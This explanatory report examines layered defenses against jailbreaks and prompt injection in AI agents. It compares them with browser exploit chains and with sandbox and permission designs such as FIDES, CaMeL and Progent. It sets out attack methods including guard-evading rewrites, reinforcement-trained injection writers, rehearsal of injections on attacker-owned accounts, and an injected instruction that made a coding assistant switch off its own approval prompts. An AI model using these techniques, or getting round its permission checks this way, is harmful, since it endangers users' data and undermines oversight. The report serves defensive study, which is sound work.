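They then combined five guards from different developers by training a program to weigh their verdicts. On average, 95% of the DualBreach prompts had passed Llama Guard 3 alone, and 88% still passed the combination. The five guards could have blocked more, but the program could overrule any of them. Google's moderation service let through only 41% to 45% of the same prompts, so at most that share would have passed if any single guard could block a prompt. But such a strict guard may also block many harmless prompts, and Huang and colleagues warn that when any guard can block a prompt, one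 poor guard can cause a high false-alarm rate.

### Learning from the final result alone

An attacker who can't separate the layers can still run a whole-pipeline search. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, did this for prompt injection by training a small language model to write injections. The writer produces a group of injections for the same task, and each one scores 1 if the defended system follows it and 0 if not. Training then uses each injection's result relative to its group:

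advantage = (result − group average) / group standard deviation

Injections with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If every injection in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the writer learns nothing about what works.

Stacking layers makes an attacker's first successful injection harder to find. Suppose the attacker generates injections in groups of ten, and one injection in 100 gets past a single layer. About one group in ten then contains a success. If a second, independent layer also lets through one in 100, only about one group in 1,000 contains an injection that passes both. The attacker may use most of the available attempts before one succeeds.

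Yin and colleagues found that when few injections succeed, a model trained to write them tends to copy those few and stop trying anything else. They changed the training to reward variety while successes are rare and to give those successes more weight. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections, injections from ordinary training succeeded 5% of the time on average across 13 benchmarks. The modified training raised this to 87%, although the attacking model was trained on only 100 examples from one of the benchmarks.

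Another solution is to also give the writer an easier target. RL-Hammer, an earlier method, trains on an undefended and a defended model together, so some injections succeed from the start. It reached 48% in the same comparison. *Heads of Security* (2026) evaluates models with attackers trained this way, each on a main target and an easier one. The easier target serves a similar purpose to the stages in STACK, because the writer can learn what makes an injection work before it has to overcome the defense.

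Agents that carry out several steps are harder to attack. On AgentDojo, the injection has to make the agent choose the tool the attacker needs and fill in details such as the recipient's address. Yin and colleagues' injections succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-5-nano, and at least one of ten worked in 38% of cases. With more varied training data, these figures rose to 52% and 75%.

None of these tests combined an agent with a separate detector. The closest evidence on that combination still comes from Zhan and colleagues' optimized strings and from the search that Nasr and colleagues ran against a classifier in front of a specially trained model. Both attacks faced only two learned layers.

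Developers can use the same methods for defense. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains attacking and defending models against each other. The attacker may edit only a designated part of the input, like a stranger who controls one email in a mailbox. The defender should ignore the injection and still complete the original task, so it can't do well by refusing everything.

### The value of knowing which layer blocked

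Feedback from failed tries can make an attacker's search far shorter. Suppose a stack has two layers, and a random try has a one in 100 chance of passing each. If the attacker can tell which layer blocked a try, they need about 100 tries on average to find something that passes the first. They can then keep that part and vary the rest until they pass the second layer, which takes about 100 more tries, for a total of about 200.

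Now suppose the attacker sees only whether the whole attack worked and can't reuse anything from a failed try. If the layers are independent, a try succeeds with probability 1/100 × 1/100, so the search takes 10,000 tries on average. With five such layers, it would take 10 billion tries, compared with 500 in the first case, because the tries needed for each layer are multiplied rather than added.

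The figure of 200 assumes that the parts of the attack don't interfere with each other, and that a part keeps working once the attacker has found it. STACK's strings did interfere with the rest of the prompt, but moderate interference doesn't raise the total much. If half of the otherwise successful second parts break the first, the second stage takes 200 tries instead of 100, and the total is 300.

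Both figures also assume that the attacker guesses at random. A search that measures its progress needs fewer tries, which is why STACK's program tests each string on 16 questions. But if a layer blocks everything, all the strings score equally badly and the program has no better one to build on.

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on independence. At the median failure correlation of 0.43 that Yang measured between judge models, the formula for the joint miss rate gives:

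0.01 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0044

An attacker without any feedback would then need only about 230 tries. Yang measured this correlation on a fixed set of dangerous actions rather than on an attacker's guesses, so the number is only an illustration. But it suggests that hiding which layer blocked a request does little for layers that tend to miss the same attacks. Hiding the layer helps most when the layers differ enough for their miss rates to multiply.

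McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the system can have the main model write the refusal. The system should also run every layer even after one has flagged the request, because a faster refusal would reveal that an early layer caused it. This uses computation on requests that will be blocked anyway.

These measures don't stop an attacker who develops the attack against a substitute classifier. To make that harder, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their classifiers or closely related ones, either as open models or through a public moderation service. They also suggest making the classifiers different from anything an attacker can obtain, by training them on private data or building them from an unreleased model.

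Even if a stack of defenses is perfectly hidden, an attacker may need to search for a working attack only once. STACK's strings work on many different questions, so an attacker can reuse them. If 10,000 tries produce a template that works on thousands of mailboxes, the effort per victim is small until the developer notices the template and blocks it.

### From jailbreaks to injected emails

A jailbreaker writes the whole prompt, reads the reply and tries again. An attacker who emails a stranger's assistant controls one message among many and doesn't know what the user will ask. The attacker usually gets no feedback unless the attack works, for example when stolen invoices arrive. This is close to the 10,000-try case, and every failed email could also alert the victim.

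However, an attacker can refine the attack on their own account and send the victim only the final email. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, connect it to a new mailbox, send that mailbox poisoned emails and ask for a summary. As the user, the attacker can see whether the assistant skipped the email, mentioned a suspicious request or opened a confirmation dialog, which may be enough to tell which layer stopped the attack.

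*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes similar conditions, training an attacker on a complete agent pipeline that returns a result only at the end of each run. Part of the reward depends on whether the agent also completed the user's own task, which an outsider usually can't know. The paper describes this as realistic if the attacker controls the environment and prepares the attack there.

A developer can hide from attackers why the product blocked an email, but would also have to hide it from ordinary users, who may want to know why an email is missing from their summary. The developer can also watch for accounts that trigger one detector hundreds of times. Both measures help less if the attacker rehearses on a substitute stack, because few attempts then reach the real product.

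A rehearsed attack may fail on the victim's system because the user's request, other emails or settings differ, or because the developer has since updated a layer. Existing experiments give only a rough idea of how much these differences matter. STACK's 33% success rate shows that attack strings can work against classifiers they weren't built for, but the attacker in that experiment wrote the whole prompt. Yin and colleagues' injections worked on many kinds of task the writer hadn't practiced on, but much less often on AgentDojo. An attacker who rehearses on the actual product has the right classifiers and only has to guess the user's situation.

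The input classifier is probably no harder to beat with an injection than with a jailbreak. *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* (2025) reports that prompts with altered characters or slightly changed wording got past injection detectors and still worked.

The output check may be a bigger obstacle. STACK and PRP defeat it by making the model write a special string next to a harmful answer, so they need somewhere to put the string. A check that examines only the tool, the recipient's address and the number of attachments gives them almost no room for it. If the check also reads the body of the outgoing message, the attacker can try to have the agent write the string there. This advantage of narrow checks is inferred from how the attacks work, because the jailbreak experiments didn't include actions like sending a message.

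### When another layer weakens the attack

How much an extra layer adds to the attacker's work depends on whether its demands conflict with those of the layers already there.

Sometimes the same change gets an attack past both layers. On one of Huang and colleagues' test sets, 1% of the original harmful questions got past Llama Guard 3. After rewriting, 97% did, and 54% also got a harmful answer from GPT-4 on the first try. An innocent story helped the questions get past the guard and didn't prevent the model from answering. An injection disguised as a routine note from "accounts" might work the same way.

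In other cases, a change that helps an attack pass one layer makes another layer more likely to block it. GCG, a well-known jailbreak method, adds a string of optimized tokens that usually looks like nonsense, and Nvidia's NeMo guard is sensitive to improbable text. On the same test set, the guard let through 99% of the rewritten questions but only 9% once GCG had added its strings. This makes the guard an excellent second layer against an attacker who relies on GCG, but the attacker can leave out the string and use the rewritten question alone. Such a conflict protects the system only if it affects every method available to the attacker.

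PRP's repeated string involves a conflict that is harder to avoid. Longer strings are generally better at fooling the guard, but the model is less likely to repeat them exactly. Mangaokar and colleagues tried lengths from 5 to 80 tokens and found that about 15 to 20 worked best. The attacker therefore has to use a string that is less effective against the guard than the best one available. Even with this compromise, the attack succeeded most of the time in many of their tests.

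Some attacks avoid conflicts by getting longer, as STACK does by using a separate part for each layer. The extra length matters little in an email, where the attacker has as much space as they want, but it could matter more in a calendar title or a short product review. A longer attack also gives the model more text to misread or get distracted by, which is part of the reason STACK failed in some cases where PAP succeeded.

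Stacking learned layers therefore works best when one layer reacts to something the attack needs to get past the other. An injection usually has to tell the agent what to do. If the model follows only clear and specific requests, and the classifier flags any email that contains one, the attacker has few ways to get past both. But honest emails contain clear requests too, so the classifier would also flag those. Yin and colleagues tested seven defenses around one model and found that those with lower attack success rates also did much more damage to ordinary tasks.

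## What browser exploit chains show about the cost of separate barriers

A web browser, like an email assistant, has to process content that strangers wrote and relies on several layers of defense. A hostile page can rarely get past all of these layers with one trick, so attackers usually need an exploit chain, a sequence of separate vulnerabilities that each get them past one barrier. Published accounts of such chains give an idea of how much work separate barriers create for an attacker and what keeps the barriers separate.

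### How a browser contains a hostile page

Most web pages include programs written in JavaScript, so visiting a page means running a stranger's code. Chrome therefore splits its work among several processes, which the operating system keeps apart. A renderer process runs the page's JavaScript and draws the page. The browser process has more access to the computer and acts on the renderers' behalf.

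The operating-system sandbox surrounds each renderer. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), published when Chrome launched, said the sandbox should help stop attackers from reading or changing the user's files, even if they can run any code they like in the renderer. On Windows, according to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a renderer's access rights are so limited that the system would refuse it nearly every existing file. The browser process opens what the renderer needs and hands it over. But drives in the old FAT format store no permissions, so malicious code in a renderer can read and write files on them.

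Site isolation, as described in Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, limits each renderer to pages from at most one site, so the browser process can block its access to other sites' cookies and data. A hostile page that takes over its own renderer should still be unable to get the cookies that keep the user logged in to a bank.

The renderer sends requests to the browser process through an interface called Mojo, and the browser process checks whether that renderer is allowed what it requested. The renderer also contains a smaller barrier. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript, has its own sandbox, which isolates the memory holding a page's JavaScript objects (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026).

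Chromium's *Site Isolation* states that Chrome's designers assume determined attackers will find a way to compromise a renderer. The designers built the outer barriers for cases where the inner ones have already failed.

### A chain from a web page to Windows

In August 2026, the security company XBOW built a chain of three vulnerabilities that let a web page start a program on Windows. The program was Calculator, which researchers traditionally use to prove that they could have run anything. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, describes the chain, and The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three bugs. They did the following:

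| Where the bug was | What it gave the attacker | What still blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A compiler in V8 | Reading and writing memory inside the V8 sandbox | The edge of the V8 sandbox |
| The decoder for animated WebP images | Running any code in the renderer | The operating-system sandbox |
| Crashpad, Chrome's crash reporter | Running code outside the renderer's sandbox | Windows' protection of its own core |

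The first bug gave the page control over memory only in the area that V8 had isolated. The image decoder works outside that area, so a bug in the decoder could corrupt memory that the first bug couldn't reach. IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* notes that the attacker's code was then running in the renderer but was still subject to Chrome's sandbox. More control over the renderer's memory would not have helped, because Windows restricts which files the renderer may open. The attacker needed a flaw in a component outside the sandbox that interacts with renderers, and the crash reporter had one.

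XBOW's chain gave the attacker only the powers of an ordinary program. Controlling the whole machine usually takes another bug, a privilege escalation, which gives an ordinary program the powers of the kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a longer chain from Anthropic that combined a browser exploit, a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation. When someone visited the attacker's page, the attacker could write directly to the kernel. They withheld the details because the browser's developers had not yet fixed the bugs.

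### Costs add, and chances can multiply

The costs of finding the bugs add up rather than multiply, though security engineers often say that layers like these multiply an attacker's costs. If the three bugs cost $10,000, $10,000 and $20,000 to find, the set costs $40,000, and a fourth barrier adds the cost of finding a fourth bug.

The total effort is the sum of the effort for each barrier, because attackers can work on each one separately. XBOW split the job into parallel campaigns with narrow goals. Mozilla also works on the sandbox separately when it looks for escapes in Firefox. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how engineers let an AI model rewrite the sandboxed process's code, as though an earlier bug had already given the model control of that process, and then look for a way out. An attacker with a copy of the browser can do this too. This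 is the case in the earlier search example that favors the attacker, who knows which layer blocked each try.

However, an attacker needs a working bug for every barrier at the same time, so the chances of having a bug for each barrier can multiply. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of having a working bug for each of three barriers, they have a complete chain 0.8% of the time. This calculation overstates the protection against a rich or skilled team, which is likely to have bugs for all the barriers if it has one for any. The protection also shrinks quickly as bugs become easier to find. With a 90% chance for each barrier, the attacker has a complete chain 73% of the time.

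Reliability multiplies in the same way. If each of three steps works on 80% of attempts, the whole chain works on about half of them. Cheng and colleagues point out that attackers may get only one attempt at a target, so the lower reliability can matter a lot.

Patches also give the defender an advantage, because fixing any one bug breaks the chain. Suppose developers have a 10% chance each month of finding and fixing any particular bug. A single bug then has a 28% chance of lasting a year, while a chain of three has a 2.3% chance if the fixes are independent. But the attacker needs to replace only the fixed bug, since the other two still work. A patch also protects only people who install it. Carlini and colleagues note that a published patch helps attackers find the bug and exploit it on machines that haven't been updated.

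### What the rewards can and cannot show

Google pays outside researchers who report bugs in Chrome, and the rewards look like prices for getting past each barrier. The figures below are from October 2026. Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026) gives the rewards for single bugs, and OKDIARIO's *Hasta 20.000 dólares por un solo error* gives the bonus for a full chain.

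| Report | Reward |
|---|---|
| Memory-corruption bug in the renderer | Up to $8,000 |
| Flaw in the V8 sandbox | $5,000 |
| Controlled memory write in the browser, network or graphics process, demonstrated from web content | Up to $20,000 |
| Serious sandbox escape that doesn't involve memory corruption | Up to $20,000 |
| Full chain from a web page | $250,000, limited to four awards |

Google had already paid all four full-chain bonuses by October 16, and it has not set a date for new ones.

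The highest rewards for a renderer bug, a V8 sandbox flaw and a memory bug in the browser process add up to $33,000. The full-chain bonus is $250,000, more than seven times as much. This gap doesn't prove that barriers multiply costs, because a reward is what Google chooses to pay and can be far from what the bug cost to find. XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI models for its chain, according to IlSoftware.it, plus the researchers' time. In August 2025, Google also paid $250,000 for a single flaw in Mojo that let an attacker escape the sandbox, as Paganini reported in *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward* (2025).

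Recent changes in the rewards also reflect Google's policy more than the difficulty of finding bugs. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that Google cut the base reward for a memory bug in Chrome to $500 in spring 2026. Google raised it to $2,000 in October, though memory bugs surely didn't become four times harder to find in those few months.

Google's rewards are better evidence of which barriers it considers hard to cross. In 2024, according to SecurityWeek, Google offered up to $55,000 for running code in a sandboxed process. In April 2026 it withdrew its special bonuses for running code in the renderer, on the grounds that AI had made such demonstrations almost routine, but kept the large bonus for a full chain. It paid $250,000, or $200,000 if the chain worked only with MojoJS switched on, a setting that lets a page's scripts send Mojo messages directly, much as a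 compromised renderer could. Google therefore seems to have valued the work beyond the renderer at about four-fifths of the total.

None of this shows what an exploit chain would cost a criminal or a government. They may pay more than Google for a bug that stays secret, and they have to weigh the risk that using the bug will reveal it.

### When one flaw crosses several barriers

Multiplying the chances of getting past each barrier assumes that each one needs its own bug. But one bug can defeat two barriers if both depend on the same component. The browser process supervises the sandbox and also enforces site isolation, so an attacker who takes it over through a flaw in Mojo doesn't need a second bug to get other sites' cookies.

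The kernel is an even more important shared component because it enforces the sandbox and keeps all the processes apart. If code in the renderer can trigger a suitable kernel bug, the attacker can take control of the machine without going through the browser process. The sandbox limits which parts of the kernel the renderer can use, but it can't block access entirely.

Shared code can have a similar effect. One Firefox bug that Mozilla published let a compromised page process send a wallpaper image to the privileged process, which would decode it. Mozilla notes that an attacker could escape the sandbox by combining this bug with one in an image decoder. If both processes used the same decoder, one decoder bug might allow both the initial break-in and the escape. This is a possibility, not a known attack, but it shows how a convenient feature can make two barriers depend on the same code.

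Barriers also fail together when none of them covers the attacker's path. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in the file server of the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone on the internet take full control of an affected machine. The flaw let an attacker write past the end of a reserved piece of memory. Compilers can add a check that catches this, but the setting FreeBSD used protected only memory declared as text characters, and this piece was declared as whole numbers. FreeBSD also loaded its kernel at a predictable address, so the attacker didn't need a second bug to find it. Carlini and colleagues might have expected the flaw to be harmless from a list of the defenses, and they learned otherwise only by having a model build the exploit.

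### What AI changed in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that built the FreeBSD exploit, in April 2026 and released it only to selected partners. Carlini and colleagues report that it found and exploited vulnerabilities in every major browser. One of its exploits chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. For several browsers, it found and combined the necessary bugs without help. People then worked with it to extend the results, including the chain that reached the kernel.

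Outsiders can't yet check most of these claims. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of the browser exploits, which will let it prove later that it had the files in April but don't show whether the exploits work. In one test, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits from bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 built two in several hundred attempts. The test imitated a Firefox page process without the browser's sandbox, so it measured only the first link of an exploit chain.

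A later benchmark, ExploitBench, did include a barrier, the V8 sandbox. It gives a model 41 known V8 bugs and tests how far the model can get with each. When Cheng and colleagues ran recent models on it, the models could often gain some control inside the sandbox, but nearly all of them failed to get out. Mythos Preview got out and ran arbitrary code in the V8 process with 21 of the 41 bugs. No other model did this in the same tests, though one did it twice when run with its developer's own supporting software. The V8 sandbox was thus a strong defense against most models but a weak one against the best. The benchmark did not test the operating-system sandbox.

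XBOW's chain came less than three months later and used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that anyone can buy access to. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build a full Chrome chain. XBOW's first submission took two months and the winning one took six days. However, the six-to-nine-month estimate comes from a company that benefits from the comparison, and XBOW's researchers were experts. In Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile*, Dolan-Gavitt stresses how much human judgment the work required. The researchers chose the targets, checked the models' conclusions and decided which bugs to combine.

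Any stack may include defenses that only make an attack tedious, and models can do tedious work quickly and cheaply. Carlini and colleagues warn that defenses that rely mainly on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker against attackers who use models. The FreeBSD exploit got around this kind of friction. To reach the flaw, an attacker needed values that would have taken up to about four billion guesses to find. Mythos Preview noticed that a different request to the same server revealed nearly all the necessary information, which left only a few guesses.

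Carlini and colleagues' examples of hard barriers include loading the kernel at a random address. An attacker who can write to the kernel's memory still doesn't know where to write, and needs a second bug that leaks an address, not just patience. A hard barrier is therefore one that requires another vulnerability to get past, and Mythos Preview often found one. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen cases in which it chained two to four Linux bugs to turn an ordinary user account into full control. Yet after several thousand scans, it could not exploit any of the Linux kernel bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, because of the kernel's layered defenses. Two Linux exploits built from already published bugs each cost less than $2,000 and took under a day.

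Mozilla's account gives the defender's view. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates that JavaScript objects share, in the privileged process. Mozilla changed the design to freeze these prototypes by default rather than fixing each case separately. Its engineers later saw many failed attempts to use this route in the AI models' logs. More attempts would not have helped because the change had removed the method.

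AI also helps defenders break chains sooner. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and a few dozen more that it fixed in other releases. Mozilla doesn't normally build exploits for the bugs it fixes, so it is unclear how many could have been links in a working chain. The fixes reduce an attacker's chance of having a bug for every barrier, while better models raise it. Neither Mozilla's nor Anthropic's account establishes which effect is larger.

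### Why the browser's barriers are worth stacking

The browser's barriers work by different mechanisms. The V8 sandbox limits which memory a script can touch, the operating-system sandbox limits what the renderer may open, and the browser process checks individual requests, so a bug that defeats one usually leaves the next intact. By contrast, two learned layers that read the same text both have to interpret it, so one story can mislead both, as DualBreach's rewritten questions often did. A classifier and an agent have different jobs, and an attack can pass one and fail at the other, but their design doesn't force the attacker to find two unrelated flaws.

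The browser also has a relatively small interface between the compromised part and the privileged part, and it checks everything that crosses. Several of the bugs that Mozilla published got past these checks, including one that exploited a gap in the code for copying values out of a sandbox. Still, engineers can list the kinds of message a renderer may send and examine how the browser process handles each one. By contrast, when an input classifier approves an email, the agent receives the whole email, including everything the attacker wrote. Chrome's User Alignment Critic is closer to the browser's design because it receives only a description of each proposed action.

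When developers correct a faulty length check in a browser and users install the update, that bug is gone and the attacker has to find another. Developers can also sometimes remove a whole class of attack, as Mozilla did with prototypes. They can train a classifier or an agent on an injection that got through, but they can't be sure that it will recognize the same trick in new words. Nasr and colleagues' search found wordings that worked against models trained on earlier attacks, and rewording an email usually takes far less work than finding a new flaw in Chrome.

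Two learned layers that read the same text therefore lack the checked interface and dependable repairs of browser barriers, and their mechanisms differ only somewhat. A rule in ordinary code, such as an allowlist of recipients, is much closer to a browser barrier, because the attacker's wording can't change it and a developer can fix its bugs.

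## Whether sandboxes and permission limits fail independently of the model

A limit enforced by ordinary code can keep working after an injection has taken over the agent, because that code doesn't interpret the emails the agent reads. Sandboxes and permission limits are therefore the layers most likely to fail independently of the model. Some do, but others rely on a model in less obvious ways, for example to decide which permissions a task needs.

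### What each limit enforces

Isolation runs the agent's code in a container or a virtual machine, and software outside blocks its access to the rest of the computer. A container shares the host computer's kernel, so one kernel bug may be enough to escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents in containers with read-only system files, restricted network access and a cap on computing resources. Such a container protects the rest of the computer, but not the files the agent needs for its task, because those have to be inside it.

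Outbound network rules limit where the isolated code can connect. A firewall or proxy outside the container blocks connections to any destination that is not on an approved list. Most such rules do not cover the data a connection carries.

Tool permissions apply to the agent's requests. A model can send an email only by producing text that requests a call to the email tool, and the surrounding software then makes or blocks the call. That software can also remove a tool or restrict its arguments, for instance by allowing Slack messages only to the user's own account.

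Chrome limits which websites its agent can read and act on. An agent that works on several sites can carry data between them, so a hijacked agent could defeat site isolation without any browser bug. Parker describes Google's defense, Agent Origin Sets. For each task, the design keeps one list of origins (roughly, websites) that the agent may read and another of those where it may also click and type. The browser withholds content from other origins, including ads embedded in a permitted page. When the planner requests a new origin, a gating function that receives no untrusted web content determines whether that origin is relevant to the task.

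A hijacked agent could also leak private data by writing it into a web address, so a fixed check restricts the addresses the model composes to known public ones. The version Google had built by December 2025 tracked only the origins the agent could write to and did not yet enforce a separate limit on reading.

### Designs that control data and tool calls

Switching off a tool doesn't help when the task needs it. Suppose the user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project and wants it sent to a manager. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that handles such tasks by tracking where data came from:

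1. When a tool returns an email, code labels the text as untrusted and stores it in a variable. The main model gets only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the contents. Code stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
3. The main model requests a message to the manager and gives the name of the summary's variable. Code fills in the contents.
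4. Before making the call, code checks whether untrusted text has entered the main model's context. If it has, the code blocks the call.

An injection in one of the emails can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient, because the model that chose the recipient never read the emails. If the main model needs information from the emails, such as whether one asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may be able to make that answer wrong, but can't fit a new instruction into it.

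CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. That model plans the actions in advance from the user's request. An interpreter, written in ordinary code, runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. It checks this record before passing a value to a tool. Developers have to rewrite the agent to use CaMeL, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

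*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools. The check compares each call with a list of permitted tools and arguments and blocks everything else, but it doesn't track data. A model writes the list for each task and updates it as the agent learns more.

In the Progent paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding those tools. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the old and new permissions. Progent applies an update automatically if it allows nothing new, but any expansion needs approval. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing the tool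 for sending email, the solver detects another expansion. The solver can't distinguish an expansion that serves the user from one that serves an attacker, since both arise from text the agent has read. Whoever approves the expansion has to make that judgment.

### Security and task completion

The designers report few or no successful attacks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office and banking software. Shi and colleagues also used ASB, another collection of attacks on agents. Narisetty and colleagues later repeated the Progent test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated cases.

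| Design and test | Attack success without it | With it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 152 injections | 0 | 41–59% by application, down from 70–99% |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Not given | 0 within its threat model | 77%, down from 84% |
| CaMeL, *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
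| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | 25.8% | 4.2% | 27% under attack, down from 45% |

The zero for FIDES depends on correct labels, which were easy to get in the test because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company that deploys FIDES has to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

FIDES lost the most tasks in banking, where completion fell from 99% to 53%, and in Slack, where it fell from 93% to 48%. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks this by design, because a poisoned file would direct the agent the same way a legitimate one does. Other failures came from the model misusing variables, and a better model helped. Completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% when OpenAI's o1 replaced GPT-4o.

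CaMeL's later results are hard to interpret. *The Devil is in the Context* reports percentages in steps of 2.5 points, so CaMeL's 2.5% attack success rate may be a single success in about 40 cases. In the same test, PromptArmor, a filter based on a language model, let through 7.5% of attacks, perhaps two cases more, while the agent completed 90% of its tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found that nearly all defenses with near-perfect scores elsewhere struggled. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), *AgentDyn* recorded no successful attacks and no completed tasks for CaMeL with any model. An agent that does nothing is secure, so an attack success rate means little without the task completion rate.

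AgentDojo gives the agent a separate tool for each kind of action, which makes permissions easier to write. The command-line agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested do everything through a single tool that runs shell commands, so restricting which tools an agent can use does little to separate safe actions from harmful ones. Permissions have to apply to the commands themselves, which is harder because many different commands can do the same thing.

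Narisetty and colleagues tried one adaptive attack on Progent. Their injections described the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorized, so that the model writing the permissions might allow it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. The softer wording probably persuaded the agent less often, which may have outweighed any gain from looser permissions. The researchers, who work for a security company, tested only one handwritten template. They leave open whether an optimized attack, or one that uses only permitted tools, would do better.

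### The condition for independence

A limit fails independently of the model only if injected text can't change its rule, its inputs or its enforcement. The rule decides what to allow. The inputs are the facts the rule uses, such as a recipient's address or the label on a document. Enforcement is the code that carries out the decision, and it has to cover every route to the action. Since the 1970s, security engineers have applied a similar standard to reference monitors, which are checkpoints that must run on every access, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify.

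| Limit | Who sets the rule | Inputs | How injected text could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending tool switched off | Developer | Name of the tool | If another tool can also send |
| Recipient allowlist | Developer or user | Recipient's address | If the agent can edit the list |
| Agent Origin Sets | A model isolated from web content | User's task and the proposed origin | Through the planner's proposals |
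| FIDES | Developer | Labels on data | Through a wrong label |
| Progent | A model, subject to approval | Tool name and arguments | Through an expansion that someone approves |

Even when a limit meets the condition, you can't multiply its miss rate by the model's to get the combined rate. Suppose an injection takes over an email assistant 20% of the time, and an allowlist lets the assistant email only the user's colleagues. Forwarding invoices to a stranger never works, however persuasive the injection is. But getting the assistant to give the user a false summary still works 20% of the time, because it doesn't involve sending anything. If a tester reports that the allowlist stops 90% of attacks, that number mostly reflects which goals the tester included. An attacker who knows the list will choose a goal it permits.

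Pattern rules like the ones Yang tested are weaker than this, because the attacker can often keep the goal and just rewrite the command.

### Settings and checks within reach

An agent that can edit its own permission settings can remove the limits on what it does. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2025 with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot could write to files in a user's project without asking, including one that held its own settings. An injected instruction made it add a line to that file that turned off the approval prompts, after which it could run commands freely. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August. Keeping the settings where the agent can't write prevents this kind of attack, but coding agents often have broad access to files, and developers may not realize that one of those files controls a safeguard.

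A check can also be placed where it can be bypassed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* mentions deployed products that stored their prompts in the browser's JavaScript, where an attacker could use developer tools to change them and skip the input checks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in the proxy version of Progent, which can't check calls to some agents' built-in tools because those calls don't pass through the proxy.

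### Permitted destinations

A network rule that permits a destination usually permits stolen data to go there too. In another case that Rehberger reported in 2025, Claude's code sandbox could connect to only a short list of addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own API. Injected instructions could make Claude upload the user's data there with the attacker's account key, which put the files in the attacker's account. The rule allowed the upload because it restricted which addresses Claude could connect to, but not which account it used there.

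Websites have the same problem, because many let strangers exchange messages. An agent limited to a shopping site can still leak a credit card number in a product review or direct message. Data can also move between permitted sites. University of Washington researchers demonstrated stealing data across sites with ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They also found the preconditions for the attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, though the attack would still require a successful injection.

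Data tracking closes some of these routes, since code can refuse to send a private value to a public destination. But information can leak even if the value is never sent. If an agent sends a routine message only when a private file contains a certain word, whoever receives the message learns that the word is there. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks through such side channels in their own system.

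### Policies and labels that a model writes

Permission rules for browser agents are hard to enforce without a model. Code can check the recipient named in an email tool call, but a browser agent's action may be just a click on element 101. That click might buy a product, post a comment or reset a password. To find out which, the permission check has to read the page, which may contain an attacker's text.

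*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense from UC Berkeley in which models label the page and code enforces the labels. A web page is a tree of nested elements. For every button, link or form field, Prismata extracts only the chain of elements that leads to it from the top of the page. A model gets this chain and the user's task, and decides whether the task needs that element. Suppose the user wants to order a bow tie, and a product review tells the agent to reset the user's password. The review isn't on the chain that leads to the account settings, so it can't influence the model's decision to disable them.

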